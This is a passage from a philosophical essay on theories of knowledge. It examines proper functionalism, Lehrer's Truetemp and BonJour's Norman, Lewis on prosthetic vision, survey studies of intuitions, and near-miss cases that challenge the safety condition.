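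Michael Bergmann, who uses proper function to explain justified belief, thinks our reaction to Swampman depends on a design we assume he has. Bergmann asks us to imagine a Swampwoman with a silicon brain. She picks up a billiard ball in the dark, has the sensation we would have, and believes she is holding something small, hard and round. Her response seems right to us. But there might be a species with bodies like hers in which that sensation normally leads to some other belief, and its members would think she was malfunctioning. If we stop assuming any design, Bergmann says, we have no reason to call her response right or wrong.

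Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* rejects this defence, although it agrees with the conclusion. They observe that Swampman still seems to know things when we picture him in conversation or writing philosophy papers, even if we keep firmly in mind that none of his organs has any function. They think this is because we accept the principle that if one person knows something, anybody who forms the same belief in the same way, in similar surroundings, knows it too. They try to refute the principle with a series of cases.

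1. Billy, a human baby, sees a red ball roll behind a screen and believes that it is still there. He knows this, though nobody taught him. Experiments suggest that by four months babies look towards the place where a hidden moving object will reappear.
2. Now suppose that, because of a birth defect, Billy believes that red balls cease to exist when they go out of sight. This is the wrong way for him to form beliefs.
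3. Suppose next that the experimenters have a laser behind the screen that destroys every red ball. Billy's belief that the ball no longer exists is now true, and reliably so, but only by accident.
4. On another planet, red balls really do vanish when somebody stops looking at them. Zork, a child of the species that lives there, naturally believes that they do, and he knows it just as the healthy Billy knows that the ball is still there.
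5. Somebody takes the Billy with the birth defect to Zork's planet. The two children see the same ball pass behind a screen, go through exactly the same brain processes, and believe that it has ceased to exist. Zork knows this and Billy doesn't.

If that is right, the principle is false, and the only remaining difference between the children is how members of their species are supposed to work. Their beliefs are equally safe and sensitive, so those conditions can't explain the difference.

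The weak point in Boyce and Moon's argument is the claim that if Billy lacks knowledge in the laboratory, he also lacks it on Zork's planet. In the laboratory, the experimenters could easily have left the laser switched off, and Billy would have been wrong. On the planet, it is a law of nature that red balls vanish, so Billy could not easily have been wrong while he was there. A safety theorist can say that Billy has knowledge on the planet but not in the laboratory, and that he seems to lack it on the planet only because we remember how badly he would do at home.

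Graham instead tries to show that Swampman has functions after all, or soon will. On the theory Graham now prefers, a part of a living thing has a function if it has helped to keep the whole alive and still exists partly for that reason. This requires a history, but not ancestors. Swampman's heart acquires the function of pumping blood as it keeps him alive, and his eyes acquire theirs as they help to keep him safe. Graham adds that Swampman, when he is created, knows much less than Davidson did. His apparent memories of childhood are false, he hasn't reasoned his way to any of his opinions, and light from the scene in front of him hasn't yet reached his eyes.

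This last point is persuasive, but it applies only to the first instant. Suppose that ten seconds later Swampman sees a heron land in the reeds. Light from the bird has entered his eyes and caused his belief, and he would have believed something else if the bird had been a duck. On Graham's view, a look like this may not give him knowledge until his eyes have done him some good, though the way he sees will not have changed in the meantime.

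If Swampman's eyes can acquire a function within his lifetime by being useful to him, though, other accidental features can too. Suppose the man damaged by cosmic rays earns his living on a quiz show where he has to name numbers that aren't prime, and he keeps up his habit partly for that reason. On Graham's theory, the habit seems to acquire the function of producing true beliefs about numbers, even though he still picks the numbers at random.

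## Reliable faculties that their owner knows nothing about

The man in the last section didn't know that 637 wasn't prime, because nothing about the number made him pick it. Keith Lehrer, an American philosopher, described a man whose beliefs follow the facts closely but who still seems to lack knowledge. In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), an experimental surgeon implants a small device, which Lehrer calls a tempucomp, in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who has no idea that it is there. Its tip, no bigger than a pinhead, sits on his scalp and measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of whatever temperature the tip has measured. It is very accurate. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer, and the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. At some point he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it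 is. Lehrer asks whether he knows this, and answers "Surely not."

Laurence BonJour described a similar figure, Norman, in 1980. Norman is clairvoyant, and his power is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this belief. BonJour concluded that Norman doesn't know where the President is. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, calls people like Norman "blindly accurate".

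### Sensitive, safe and reliable

Lehrer and BonJour aimed their cases at reliabilism, but the cases are just as hard for sensitivity and safety.

1. Truetemp's belief is sensitive. If it had been 103 degrees, the device would have registered 103, and he would have believed that it was 103.
2. It meets Nozick's adherence condition. In slightly different situations where it is 104 degrees, the device still makes him think so.
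3. It is safe, because in no close world does the device make him think that it is 104 degrees when it isn't.
4. It is safe on the global versions too, because the device would also have been right about any other temperature he might easily have met.

Norman's belief is also sensitive. If the President had been in Chicago, Norman would have believed that the President was there, or would have had no opinion.

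These verdicts assume that the device could not easily have been inaccurate. If the surgeon nearly fitted a badly calibrated one, Truetemp is like Tom, who happened to pick the only working thermometer from a box, and Truetemp's belief is arguably unsafe. So we should imagine a careful surgeon who tests every device before using it. Since the device then works as its designer intended, Plantinga's requirement of proper function doesn't obviously prevent Truetemp's belief from being knowledge either.

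### Prosthetic eyes and lucky hallucinations

One might still suspect that something is wrong with how Truetemp's thoughts connect to the weather. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) raised a similar issue about sight when he asked what separates seeing from a hallucination that happens to match what is there.

In one of Lewis's examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain and a light meter on his head. Whenever the meter registers enough light, the electrodes give him the visual experience of a certain landscape. A landscape just like it happens to be in front of him. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see it. In another example, a blind person has a prosthetic eye made of a miniature television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain. It produces experiences that match whatever is in front of the camera. Lewis thought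 this person does see, even though the process is quite unlike normal eyesight.

How often the process works makes no difference. A lucky run of matching hallucinations could last for years without becoming sight. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, and at that moment its owner would see. What matters, Lewis argued, is how the experience would have varied with the scene. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

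- any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
- scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The prosthetic eye passes this test, but the light meter fails it, since a different landscape that was just as bright would have caused the same experience. Lewis allowed that the condition can be met to different degrees, so it may be unclear whether someone with a very crude prosthetic eye can see.

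The tempucomp also passes if we replace scenes with temperatures and experiences with thoughts. Across a wide range, different temperatures would have caused different thoughts, each matching the temperature that caused it. Truetemp therefore resembles the person with the prosthetic eye rather than the blind man with the light meter.

Lewis's test also excludes some people who meet the sensitivity and safety conditions. In one of his examples, a computer predicts a man's random hallucinations from his brain states and lights up a screen in front of him to match. His experience always matches the screen, but only because the screen follows his brain. Lewis denied that the man sees, because his experience doesn't causally depend on the screen. For the same reason, the test excludes Temp, whose hidden helper heats the room to match a broken thermometer. It also excludes the man with the brain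 lesion, because different conditions of his brain would not have caused a range of different beliefs. But the test is too strict for knowledge in general, because someone who could smell gas and nothing else would surely know about a leak.

Unlike the prosthetic eye, which produces visual experience, the tempucomp produces only thoughts. Lewis mentions people with "blindsight", who say they have no visual experience but pick up information about what is in front of them as if they did. He found it unclear whether someone without visual experience could see, and left such cases aside. Truetemp has something like blindsight for temperature. If he lacks knowledge, it must be because he has nothing to go on from his own point of view, which is the basis of BonJour's argument.

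### The argument from Norman's standpoint

BonJour considers two ways of filling in Norman's story. In one, Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, and would give up his belief about the President if he became convinced that he wasn't. Since he has no evidence of any such power, BonJour calls his belief in it irrational and holds that this infects the belief about the President, which depends on it. In the other, Norman has no belief about being clairvoyant. This version is the more important one, since it doesn't saddle him with an extra, unreasonable belief. The argument runs as follows:

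1. As far as Norman knows or believes, there is no way he could have learnt where the President is.
2. Someone who can see no way in which he could have learnt something has sufficient reason to treat his belief as a hunch and give it up.
3. So it is irrational and irresponsible of Norman to keep his belief.
4. A belief that it is irrational and irresponsible to keep is not justified.
5. Knowledge requires justification.
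6. So Norman doesn't know that the President is in New York.

How reliable Norman actually is doesn't come into it, so making his belief safer or more sensitive cannot help him.

Nozick would reject premise 5, since he left justification out of his account of knowledge. But BonJour could drop the word "justified" and say that nobody knows anything it is irrational for them to believe, which is harder to deny. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects instead to the ideas of rationality and responsibility on which the argument relies.

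Premise 2 seems to be the weakest. A two-year-old who sees her father come in has no idea how she gets information about him, but it isn't irresponsible of her to believe that he is there. BonJour could answer that she has never considered the matter, while an adult who did would have plenty of reasons to trust his eyes, and Norman would have none to trust his faculty. But then the argument concerns whether Norman would find reasons for his belief if he examined it, rather than how he formed it, and we need a reason to think that knowledge depends on that.

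Requiring a person to have reason to think a faculty reliable before he relies on it also threatens a regress. He must get that reason through some faculty, and he then needs a reason to rely on that faculty too.

According to *Chapter 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection*, Mattey's (2002) lecture notes on Lehrer's book, Lehrer distinguishes having correct information from knowing that it is correct, and wants to explain the second. Truetemp has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are correct, so he has the information without knowing that it is correct. Lehrer answers the charge that this asks too much of people by saying that they don't need a separate belief about the source of each belief. It is enough, roughly, that they accept that they are trustworthy and reliable in what they accept.

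That reply makes it harder to exclude Truetemp, who presumably thinks he is as trustworthy as anyone else. Lehrer needs to explain why this general confidence doesn't cover Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature. The best explanation is that Truetemp would have no answer if somebody raised the obvious objection and asked how he could tell.

### Does Truetemp have a reason to doubt himself?

A defeater is something a person believes or has evidence for that removes the justification for another of his beliefs. For example, learning that a wall is under red light defeats the belief that it is red. Plantinga replies that the person in cases of this kind has a defeater. Truetemp is an ordinary adult, so he knows that people can't tell the temperature to the degree just by finding a number in their heads. When he becomes convinced that it is 104 degrees, he has good reason to think that something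 odd is going on.

Goldman similarly says that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed himself having inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Since he has noticed none, he ought to conclude that he is not clairvoyant.

Goldman's version doesn't work if Norman's power has never operated before, because he would have no earlier successes to notice. BonJour also stipulates that Norman has no evidence against the possibility of clairvoyance. Such an adult is hard to imagine, and readers may be unable to avoid assuming he has the ordinary evidence. If so, Plantinga's reply explains their reaction, but it doesn't show what we should say about a Norman who really has no defeater.

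We can test this by removing Truetemp's grounds for doubt. Suppose he grew up on an island where everyone has had a tempucomp since birth and nobody knows about the devices. The islanders find they can tell how warm it is and plan their fishing around it. It would be strange to insist that none of them ever knows the temperature, since most of us know in the dark whether our arms are bent, though few of us could say how.

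An internalist can reply that the islanders have a lifetime of evidence that their thoughts about the temperature are right, because the water freezes when they expect it to. To test whether they know the temperature because of this evidence or because their faculty is reliable, we would need someone with no reason to trust or doubt his new faculty. An adult can hardly be in that position, but a newborn baby is in it with all her faculties. If she can come to know anything by using them, a person doesn't always need a reason to trust a faculty before he can gain knowledge from it.

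Plantinga's reply still counts against safety as a complete account of knowledge. Truetemp's reason for doubt is misleading, since his device works perfectly, and having that reason doesn't make his belief any less safe. So a safety theorist who wants to say that Truetemp doesn't know has to add that a person who knows has no undefeated reason to doubt. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) takes this approach. It rejects several other reliabilist replies and explains the defeater through the mechanisms people use to monitor their own thinking. When these work properly, thoughts with no apparent source arouse suspicion. This explanation has the advantage of covering the detail that the tempucomp also makes Truetemp accept its readings. He feels no suspicion only because the surgery has suppressed it.

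### Having a thought and accepting it

Nagel's reply also relies on that detail, and it denies that the beliefs are reliably formed. The tempucomp puts a thought about the temperature into Truetemp's head, and he then accepts it. Thinking of 104 degrees is not the same as believing that it is 104 degrees. The process that produces his belief therefore includes the acceptance, and we should ask how reliable the whole process is.

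Nagel borrows a distinction from psychology between automatic thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, and controlled thinking, such as long division. Checking where a thought came from can be either. If someone asks what you had for breakfast, you answer immediately, relying on how vivid and easy the memory feels. If the police ask because somebody has died of poisoning, you stop and reconstruct the morning. Odd thoughts tend to prompt a controlled check, which is only as good as the reasons a person can bring to mind. Truetemp has no such reasons but accepts an odd thought anyway. Accepting thoughts this way is not a reliable method in general, and he would have accepted a wrong reading just as readily.

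This explains well why Truetemp strikes us as gullible, but it doesn't apply to every version of the case. The surgeon could add a hidden safety switch, so that the device makes Truetemp accept its readings only while they are accurate. Nagel answers that this is arbitrary, because acceptance as we know it depends on what is available to consciousness, and the switch is not. But an implant that produces thoughts is also unfamiliar, and the revised process could not easily lead him to a falsehood. Even without the switch, his belief is safe if the device could not easily have failed. Many people wouldn't notice if their eyes began to distort colours slightly, and we don't conclude that they never knew the colour of anything.

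Nagel's other suggestion is that Truetemp never consciously accepts anything, and that his belief simply forms, as beliefs about faces do. Reliabilists can then insist that nothing is wrong with his belief. Nagel thinks we misjudge it because the stories put us in a self-conscious frame of mind, which makes it hard to evaluate someone who isn't thinking about his own thinking.

Goldman had explained the reaction differently. In his view, we judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with a mental stock of good and bad examples, and the way Truetemp forms his beliefs resembles none of the good ones. Nagel objects that if the way a belief was formed matches no example, we should have no opinion of it instead of a negative one. Goldman also suggested that clairvoyance reminds people of discredited claims about psychic powers, which may explain the reaction to Norman but not to Truetemp.

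### Whose ability is it?

John Greco accepts that Truetemp doesn't know, and his explanation doesn't require Truetemp to reflect. Greco thinks knowledge has to come from a person's own cognitive character, the stable set of abilities and habits with which they form beliefs. Truetemp gets the temperature right because of the tempucomp's reliability rather than his own. Greco and Daniel Breyer explain what makes an ability a person's own by its integration, the extent to which it interacts and cooperates with the rest of the person's thinking.

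The best reason to call Truetemp's device unintegrated is that his other beliefs make no difference to what it makes him accept. If the device made him think it was 104 degrees, he would presumably still think so after seeing frost on the window. The problem can't be that the device is artificial, since a person with a prosthetic eye can see, or that he doesn't control it, since he doesn't control his retinas either.

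Suppose he lives with the device for a year. He learns to take a coat when the number is low, and he begins to distrust a number that conflicts with shivering. Many people would now be more willing to say that he knows the temperature, although he still has no idea that there is a device in his head. On this view, his ignorance of the faculty never mattered. But the year has also given him evidence, since the numbers have regularly matched how he feels and what he sees. Adults tend to gain integration and evidence together, so Greco and BonJour can usually agree about who knows. They disagree about animals and small children, whose faculties are well integrated but who have no opinions about them, and Greco's view seems better in those cases.

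Sankey (2022), in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, asks whether what Truetemp lacks is intellectual virtue. Some philosophers use this term for a reliable capacity such as sight or memory, and others for a character trait such as open-mindedness. Sankey argues that Truetemp has neither. To count as a virtue, a capacity must be a skill, like an archer's, which takes instruction and practice, and Truetemp has practised nothing. He also lacks curiosity and conscientiousness, because he doesn't ask where his thoughts come from or whether they are right. Sankey adds that Truetemp is not to blame for this, since the surgery caused it.

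Both halves of the argument exclude too much. If every virtue must be a skill acquired by practice, ordinary colour vision isn't a virtue, because people don't learn to see colours by practising. If natural capacities count without practice, as Sankey allows when describing the view, it is unclear why an implanted one shouldn't. Knowledge doesn't require good intellectual character either, since an incurious and careless man can know that it is raining by looking out of the window.

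A different response is that Truetemp does know, but only in an undemanding sense. Mattey applies Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge to the case. Truetemp has animal knowledge but lacks reflective knowledge, the higher kind, because he has no idea how his belief connects to the truth. Lehrer is explaining reflective knowledge, while his opponents are explaining animal knowledge. Mattey concludes that they don't really disagree, since there is no such thing as knowledge without qualification.

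This does not resolve the disagreement, because Sosa ties even animal knowledge to the person's own competence, and Greco denies that the tempucomp gives Truetemp such a competence. The two senses of knowledge also don't explain why people hesitate to say that Truetemp knows. We don't hesitate to say that a dog that smells its dinner knows it is there, though the dog has only animal knowledge. The difference seems to be that Truetemp could have asked himself how he knows.

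### Cochlear implants and other new senses

Some real people have gained new ways of perceiving from a device. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve through electrodes. In experiments published by Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in 1969, blind people learnt to make out objects from a television camera's picture, which a grid of vibrating points relayed to the skin of their backs.

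In *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, Beebe (2004) argues from studies of people who receive a new sense that Lehrer's description of Truetemp leaves too much out. Nobody forms accurate beliefs with a new sense immediately. The brain must first reorganise itself and the person must acquire new skills, which is a long and difficult process. Since Truetemp forms accurate beliefs from the start, the surgeon must have given him the results of that whole process, including the reorganised brain, and not just implanted a device. Beebe reports that once readers realise this, they no longer think that Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified.

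Adaptation works much as Beebe supposed. Adults who lose their hearing and receive a cochlear implant often find speech hard to make out at first, and typically improve most over the first months. People who were born deaf do far better if they receive the implant in early childhood. Those who receive it as adults may become aware of sounds but often understand little speech through the implant alone.

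However, the process these patients go through both changes their brains and lets them compare what they hear with moving lips, written words and what other people tell them. They know they have an implant, and they learn from experience how far to trust it. Truetemp has the changed brain but neither this knowledge nor this experience. An internalist can therefore accept everything Beebe says about the surgery and still hold that the checking is what justifies the patients.

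A child who received her cochlear implant as a baby is a better example for the reliabilist. At three she knows nothing about electrodes and has never wondered whether her hearing is reliable, but when her mother calls from the next room, she knows that her mother is calling. Like Truetemp, she has an artificial faculty that somebody else put there, and she doesn't know what it is. Unlike him, she hears sounds rather than only having thoughts, and her hearing has developed along with the rest of her mind. Greco's idea of integration fits this comparison better than BonJour's demand for reasons does.

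### Asking people about Truetemp

Experimenters have tested how widespread and how stable Lehrer's "surely not" reaction is. *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) reports a survey of 228 people that used a simpler story than Lehrer's. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right when he estimates the temperature, though he is unaware of the change. He comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Participants rated the claim that he knows this from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 2.8 when they read this story first, 2.4 when they had just read about a chemistry professor who plainly knows something, and 3.2 when they had just read about a man who guesses the result of a coin toss.

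Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not treat reactions to the case as evidence. They also pointed out that Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge just before he introduces Truetemp, which may have made his readers less willing to say that Truetemp knows.

Jennifer Wright reported a similar effect in 2010 with a yes-or-no question. A 2012 study gave weaker support. The differences were not statistically significant for most participants, and the effect was reversed among the 28 people who most enjoyed thinking hard. Ziółkowski ran the test three times, once in Polish and twice in English, and found no effect of order in any of them (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, 2019).

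Those samples might still have been too small to detect a small effect. In 2023, researchers published three much larger experiments, with 1,626, 740 and 555 participants. The table gives average ratings on the five-point scale or the percentage who said that Charles knows.

| Experiment | Truetemp story alone or first | After clear knowledge | After a lucky guess | After fake barns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
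| Swain and colleagues, rating | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | not reported |
| 2023 repeat, rating | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 | not tested |
| Wright, falling rock | not reported | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| 2023 repeat | 39% | 41% | 57% | 52% |
| Wright, implanted device | not reported | 57% | 84% | not tested |
| 2023 repeat | 61% | 65% | 68% | not tested |

In the repeat of the original experiment, the three average ratings did not differ significantly overall. A planned comparison found a rating about a tenth of a standard deviation lower after the chemistry professor case, a barely significant difference. The version with the implanted device, which follows Lehrer's wording almost exactly, also showed no significant effect of order.

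Only the falling-rock case with a yes-or-no question gave a clear effect. People were more willing to say that Charles knows after reading about the lucky guess, as Wright had found. But they were also more willing after reading about fake barns, where Wright had found the opposite. The researchers were inclined to treat this result as a fluke because the other experiments hadn't produced it. It is too early to rule out an effect that depends on the exact wording and the form of the question, but Swain and colleagues' broader claim no longer has good support.

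Other differences in the 2023 results are larger than any effect of order. When participants read the falling-rock story by itself, their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, towards agreeing that Charles knows. When other participants had to answer yes or no to the same story, only 39 per cent said that he does, compared with 61 per cent for the story with the implanted device. The participants came from separate experiments, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The stories also differ in that the one with the device explains how Charles's thoughts come to be accurate, while the one with the rock only states that they are.

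Most of the people who read Lehrer's own version therefore disagreed with him. Some may have been using "know" loosely, as people must have been when they said Gerald knew a falsehood about fake houses. Still, the result casts doubt on any argument that starts by assuming Truetemp obviously doesn't know. BonJour's argument can still hold, because it rests on premises about what it is rational to believe.

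## Good faculties that nearly failed

Truetemp and the man with the brain lesion suggest that a belief can be safe without being knowledge. Safety theorists can accept that and add another condition. It would be worse for them if somebody could know something she could easily have been wrong about, because then safety would not be necessary for knowledge. Several philosophers have tried to describe such a person, whose eyes, memory or clock work as they should, although something very nearly went wrong.

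### Three near misses

Juan Comesaña told a story of this kind about himself in 2005. Juan is on his way to a Halloween party at Andy's house, which is hard to find, so Andy has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy at once, so that he can move the party to Adam's house, down the right-hand road. Juan nearly dresses up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left-hand road, and he believes her. He surely knows where the party is. But in a close world he wears the costume, hears the same words from Judy, believes them, and is wrong, because Andy moves the party.

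In Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh's example (2004), a man pours himself a glass of water and correctly believes that he is drinking pure water. The woman beside him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a toxin in his glass that he could neither see nor taste. He is wrong in the close worlds where her ticket loses. In their companion example, a person who nearly took a drug that impairs memory remembers something perfectly well.

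Christoph Kelp (2009) adapted Russell's stopped clock. An enemy wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock, whatever the time really is. The enemy will do whatever it takes, but he is lazy and will act only if Russell doesn't come down at 8:22 of his own accord. Russell does, so the enemy does nothing, and Russell reads the time from a working clock. If he had come down a minute later, the clock would have shown 8:22 at 8:23. His belief therefore seems unsafe. It is also insensitive, since he would still have believed that it was 8:22 if it had been 8:23.

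### Lewis's censor

Kelp's story resembles an example Harry Frankfurt used in a debate about moral responsibility. A man decides by himself to do something, unaware that somebody is standing by to make him do it if he wavers. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible for what he did, because the person standing by played no part in it.

Lewis described a similar figure in his paper on sight, which also contains the prosthetic eye case. A man's eye works normally, and the scene in front of him gives him a matching experience. A censor would give him this same experience if the scene were different, but since it isn't, the censor does nothing. Lewis held that seeing requires experience to vary with the scene, and this man's experience would not have varied. Lewis found the case hard, but concluded that the man was hallucinating.

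Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that the man obviously sees. (Bruce Le Catt was Lewis himself, writing under his cat's name.) The reply keeps the idea that experience must depend on the scene, but allows the dependence to run in steps:

1. The scene affects the man's optic nerve, and the nerve produces his experience. The censor checks the scene early on, and would intervene only after the nerve.
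2. If the scene had been different, the nerve would have been in a different state.
3. Now suppose that the nerve had been in that different state, with everything before it just as it actually was. The censor would already have checked the scene, found it to be the right one, and stood down. So the nerve would have produced a different experience.
4. The experience therefore depends on the nerve, and the nerve on the scene, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene.

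Russell's belief depends on the time in the same way, because the position of the clock's wheels depends on the time. If the wheels had been a minute further on, with the enemy already idle, the hands would have shown 8:23 and Russell would have believed it was 8:23.

Le Catt added that the censor must be separate from the mechanism of sight. The same seems true of Russell's enemy and the clock. If a part inside the clock made it show 8:22 whenever Russell came downstairs at any other time, he could hardly learn the time from it.

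### Danger that has already passed

Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, agrees that Juan, the drinker and Russell all have knowledge, but denies that their beliefs are unsafe. Suppose somebody releases poison gas into your house, and you put on your gas mask just as the gas comes under the door. You were in great danger a moment ago, but now you can breathe safely. Likewise, Juan was in danger of a false belief while he was thinking about the costume. By the time he speaks to Judy, he looks nothing like Michael, and she gives reliable directions to everyone who looks nothing like Michael. The drinker's danger ended when his neighbour won, and Russell's ended when he decided to come down at 8:22.

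This diagnosis depends on how we decide which worlds are close. Bogardus thinks we should start from ordinary counterfactuals, not from impressions of similarity. In one of Lewis's examples, it is true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, although a world where the wire failed and nothing happened looks much more like ours. So we should ask whether Juan, standing at the crossroads without a costume, would be right if he believed Judy, and he would be.

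The belief based on the stopped clock is still unsafe. If the woman at the station looked again a minute later, she would be wrong, whereas Russell would see his clock move on to 8:23. But Gloria's case is a problem. Her sister spun the hands of Gloria's clock and left them at the right time by luck. The prank was over before Gloria looked, so her belief is safe on Bogardus's test, yet she doesn't know the time. If safety has to count past near misses to explain why she doesn't know, Russell's lie-in seems to count too.

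McBride, in *Safety*, also defends the verdict that Juan's belief is safe, because Juan's decision keeps him out of the costume in every close world. McBride thinks that if Juan had instead tossed a coin to decide whether to wear the costume, he would not know where the party was. That is hard to believe, since Judy's directions are equally good either way. McBride says the same about a version where Judy tosses a coin to decide whether to have the party moved. That verdict is much more plausible, because the chance affects Judy's reliability as a guide and not just what Juan is wearing.

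### The atomic clock

Bogardus then describes a case where the danger is still present when the person forms the belief. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office at a cereal factory, and she knows how accurate it is. It keeps time with a sensor that detects changes in caesium atoms, and the decay of a radioactive isotope nearby could wreck the sensor. Very improbably, somebody has left such an isotope beside the clock. It may decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25, and each minute is equally likely. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and reads the time correctly.

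Bogardus thinks she plainly knows it. Her evidence is good, her method is reliable, and her faculties are working properly in suitable surroundings. But in a great many close worlds the isotope has already decayed, and she finds the clock stuck at 8:22 when she arrives at 8:21 or 8:24.

| Who nearly went wrong | Close world where the belief is false | Is the danger over when the belief forms? |
|---|---|---|
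| Juan | he dresses as Michael, and Andy moves the party | yes |
| The drinker | his neighbour loses the lottery and drugs the water | yes |
| Russell | he comes down a minute later, and the enemy has set the clock to 8:22 | yes |
| Smith | the isotope has decayed, and she arrives at another minute | no |

The example has the clock freeze at 8:22 so that Smith would have the same belief in the bad worlds, but this weakens it. If the isotope had decayed and Smith had still arrived at 8:22, the frozen clock would have given her the right time. So her arrival time has to vary too, although Bogardus treats Russell's arrival time as settled. We can avoid this if safety also covers other beliefs she might have formed by the same method. The decay could then make the clock jump back to 8:15 instead, and a decay just before she looks would be enough to mislead her.

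Bogardus compares the clock to a sturdy bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. The bridge is unsafe to cross, but it stays sturdy until Godzilla hits it. On this view, knowledge is like sturdiness. It depends on the actual condition of the person's method, while safety depends on what is likely to happen to that method.

One could reply that Smith's belief is safe but not safely safe, meaning that it could easily have been unsafe. Similarly, someone might say he crossed the bridge safely, though he very nearly didn't. Bogardus answers that the closest worlds where Smith forms her belief also contain the isotope and are like ours in every other way that matters to her, so if her belief is unsafe there, it is unsafe here too.

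### Denying that they know

The simplest way to defend the safety condition is to deny that the subjects in these cases have knowledge. Pritchard thinks Russell lacks it because, although he reads the clock skilfully, he is subject to environmental luck, like Henry among the fake barns. McBride similarly denies that the drinker and Smith have knowledge.

The denial is more plausible for Smith than for Russell. If the isotope had a 99 per cent chance of decaying before she arrived, her correct reading was a fluke, and it is no longer obvious that she knows the time. If the chance was one in a million, she surely knows, but it is much less clear that she could easily have been wrong. We seem less willing to say that she knows as the danger rises, which is what a safety theorist would expect. But Russell could very easily have stayed in bed for another minute, and it still seems that he knows.

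Bogardus points out that these examples cannot refute Williamson's circular version of safety, because anyone who judges that Smith knows will not count the case where the clock is frozen as similar.

Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, argues that denying knowledge has a cost of its own. The argument uses Williamson's example of a citizen who goes on believing that Lincoln is President after the assassination, because the news has not reached him. Anthony Brueckner and M. Oreste Fiocco pointed out in 2002 that one millisecond before Lincoln's death, this citizen still seems to know that Lincoln is President. But he would have been wrong if Lincoln had died a millisecond sooner. Williamson's response implies that the citizen has already lost his knowledge. Zhao objects as follows:

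1. One millisecond before the death, the belief is true. It is unsafe only because a world where Lincoln is already dead is close.
2. That world is close partly because Lincoln actually dies a millisecond later. If he had lived on, a world where he was already dead would have been too different to count.
3. So whether the citizen knows something now depends on what happens next.

It seems fine for knowledge that it will rain tomorrow to depend on tomorrow's weather, but it is much odder for knowledge of who is President now to depend on what happens in the next millisecond.

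Step 2 is the weak point. Lincoln lived for about nine hours after he was shot, so a millisecond before the end he was already dying. His condition at that moment is enough to make his earlier death an easy possibility. Even if he had somehow rallied, he could still easily have been dead by then. Zhao's argument therefore works against safety theorists who compare whole histories, including what comes later, but not against those who ask what could easily have happened given how things stood at the time.

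### Including the working clock in the method

Other defenders of safety accept that Smith and Russell know, and revise the condition or how it applies. *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (Bogardus and Marxen 2013) discusses a reply by Fernando Broncano-Berrocal, who holds that reading a working clock and reading a broken one are different methods, even if they feel the same. Smith read a working clock, and that method would not easily have misled her. She could easily have read a broken one, but safety concerns only the method she used.

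To support this, Broncano-Berrocal proposed the three conditions for sameness of method that Hirvelä later adapted. One is that a person must be using the second method in circumstances where the first is reliable. Bogardus and Marxen object that this makes it impossible to use a bad method twice. Suppose a man predicts elections from the patterns in curdling cheese, and is right once by luck. His method isn't reliable in any circumstances, so nothing he does on another occasion counts as using the same method. His belief therefore counts as safe, because there is no world where he uses that method and is wrong.

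Bogardus and Marxen also object that, on Broncano-Berrocal's conditions, a method could never fail because of the circumstances. An ordinary calculator is reliable on a desk and unreliable at the bottom of the sea. Most of us would say that somebody who took it there was using the same method in a bad place, but on these conditions she would be using a new one. Broncano-Berrocal points out that getting home in Terry's taxi when Terry is sober does seem like a different way of getting home from doing so when he is drunk. Bogardus and Marxen find this comparison appealing, but think it is better to say that one method works in some circumstances and fails in others.

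Bogardus and Marxen's most serious objection is that if Smith's method is reading a working clock, Henry's could be looking at a real barn. Nobody who looks at a real barn can be wrong to think that there is a barn, so Henry's belief would be safe even if he had already mistaken forty barn fronts for barns. Broncano-Berrocal replies that Henry relies on features that barns and barn fronts share, whereas Smith's method is reliable because her clock is reliable. Bogardus and Marxen find no principle that justifies treating the two cases differently.

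The clock and barn cases may differ in a relevant way, since the clock is the instrument Smith uses, while the barn is what Henry's belief is about. A safety theorist could hold the instrument fixed across nearby possibilities and let the object vary. But this doesn't help with the drinker, since the water itself nearly changed. *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, a doctoral thesis (Mortini 2022), gives a similar example. You find a bowl of grapes in the kitchen just before your flatmate, who wants them for himself, can replace them with fakes. You seem to know that they are grapes, although the grapes are the object of your belief and not an instrument. Holding the instrument fixed also revives the problem of Tom, who picked the only working thermometer from a box.

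### Kelp's dilemma

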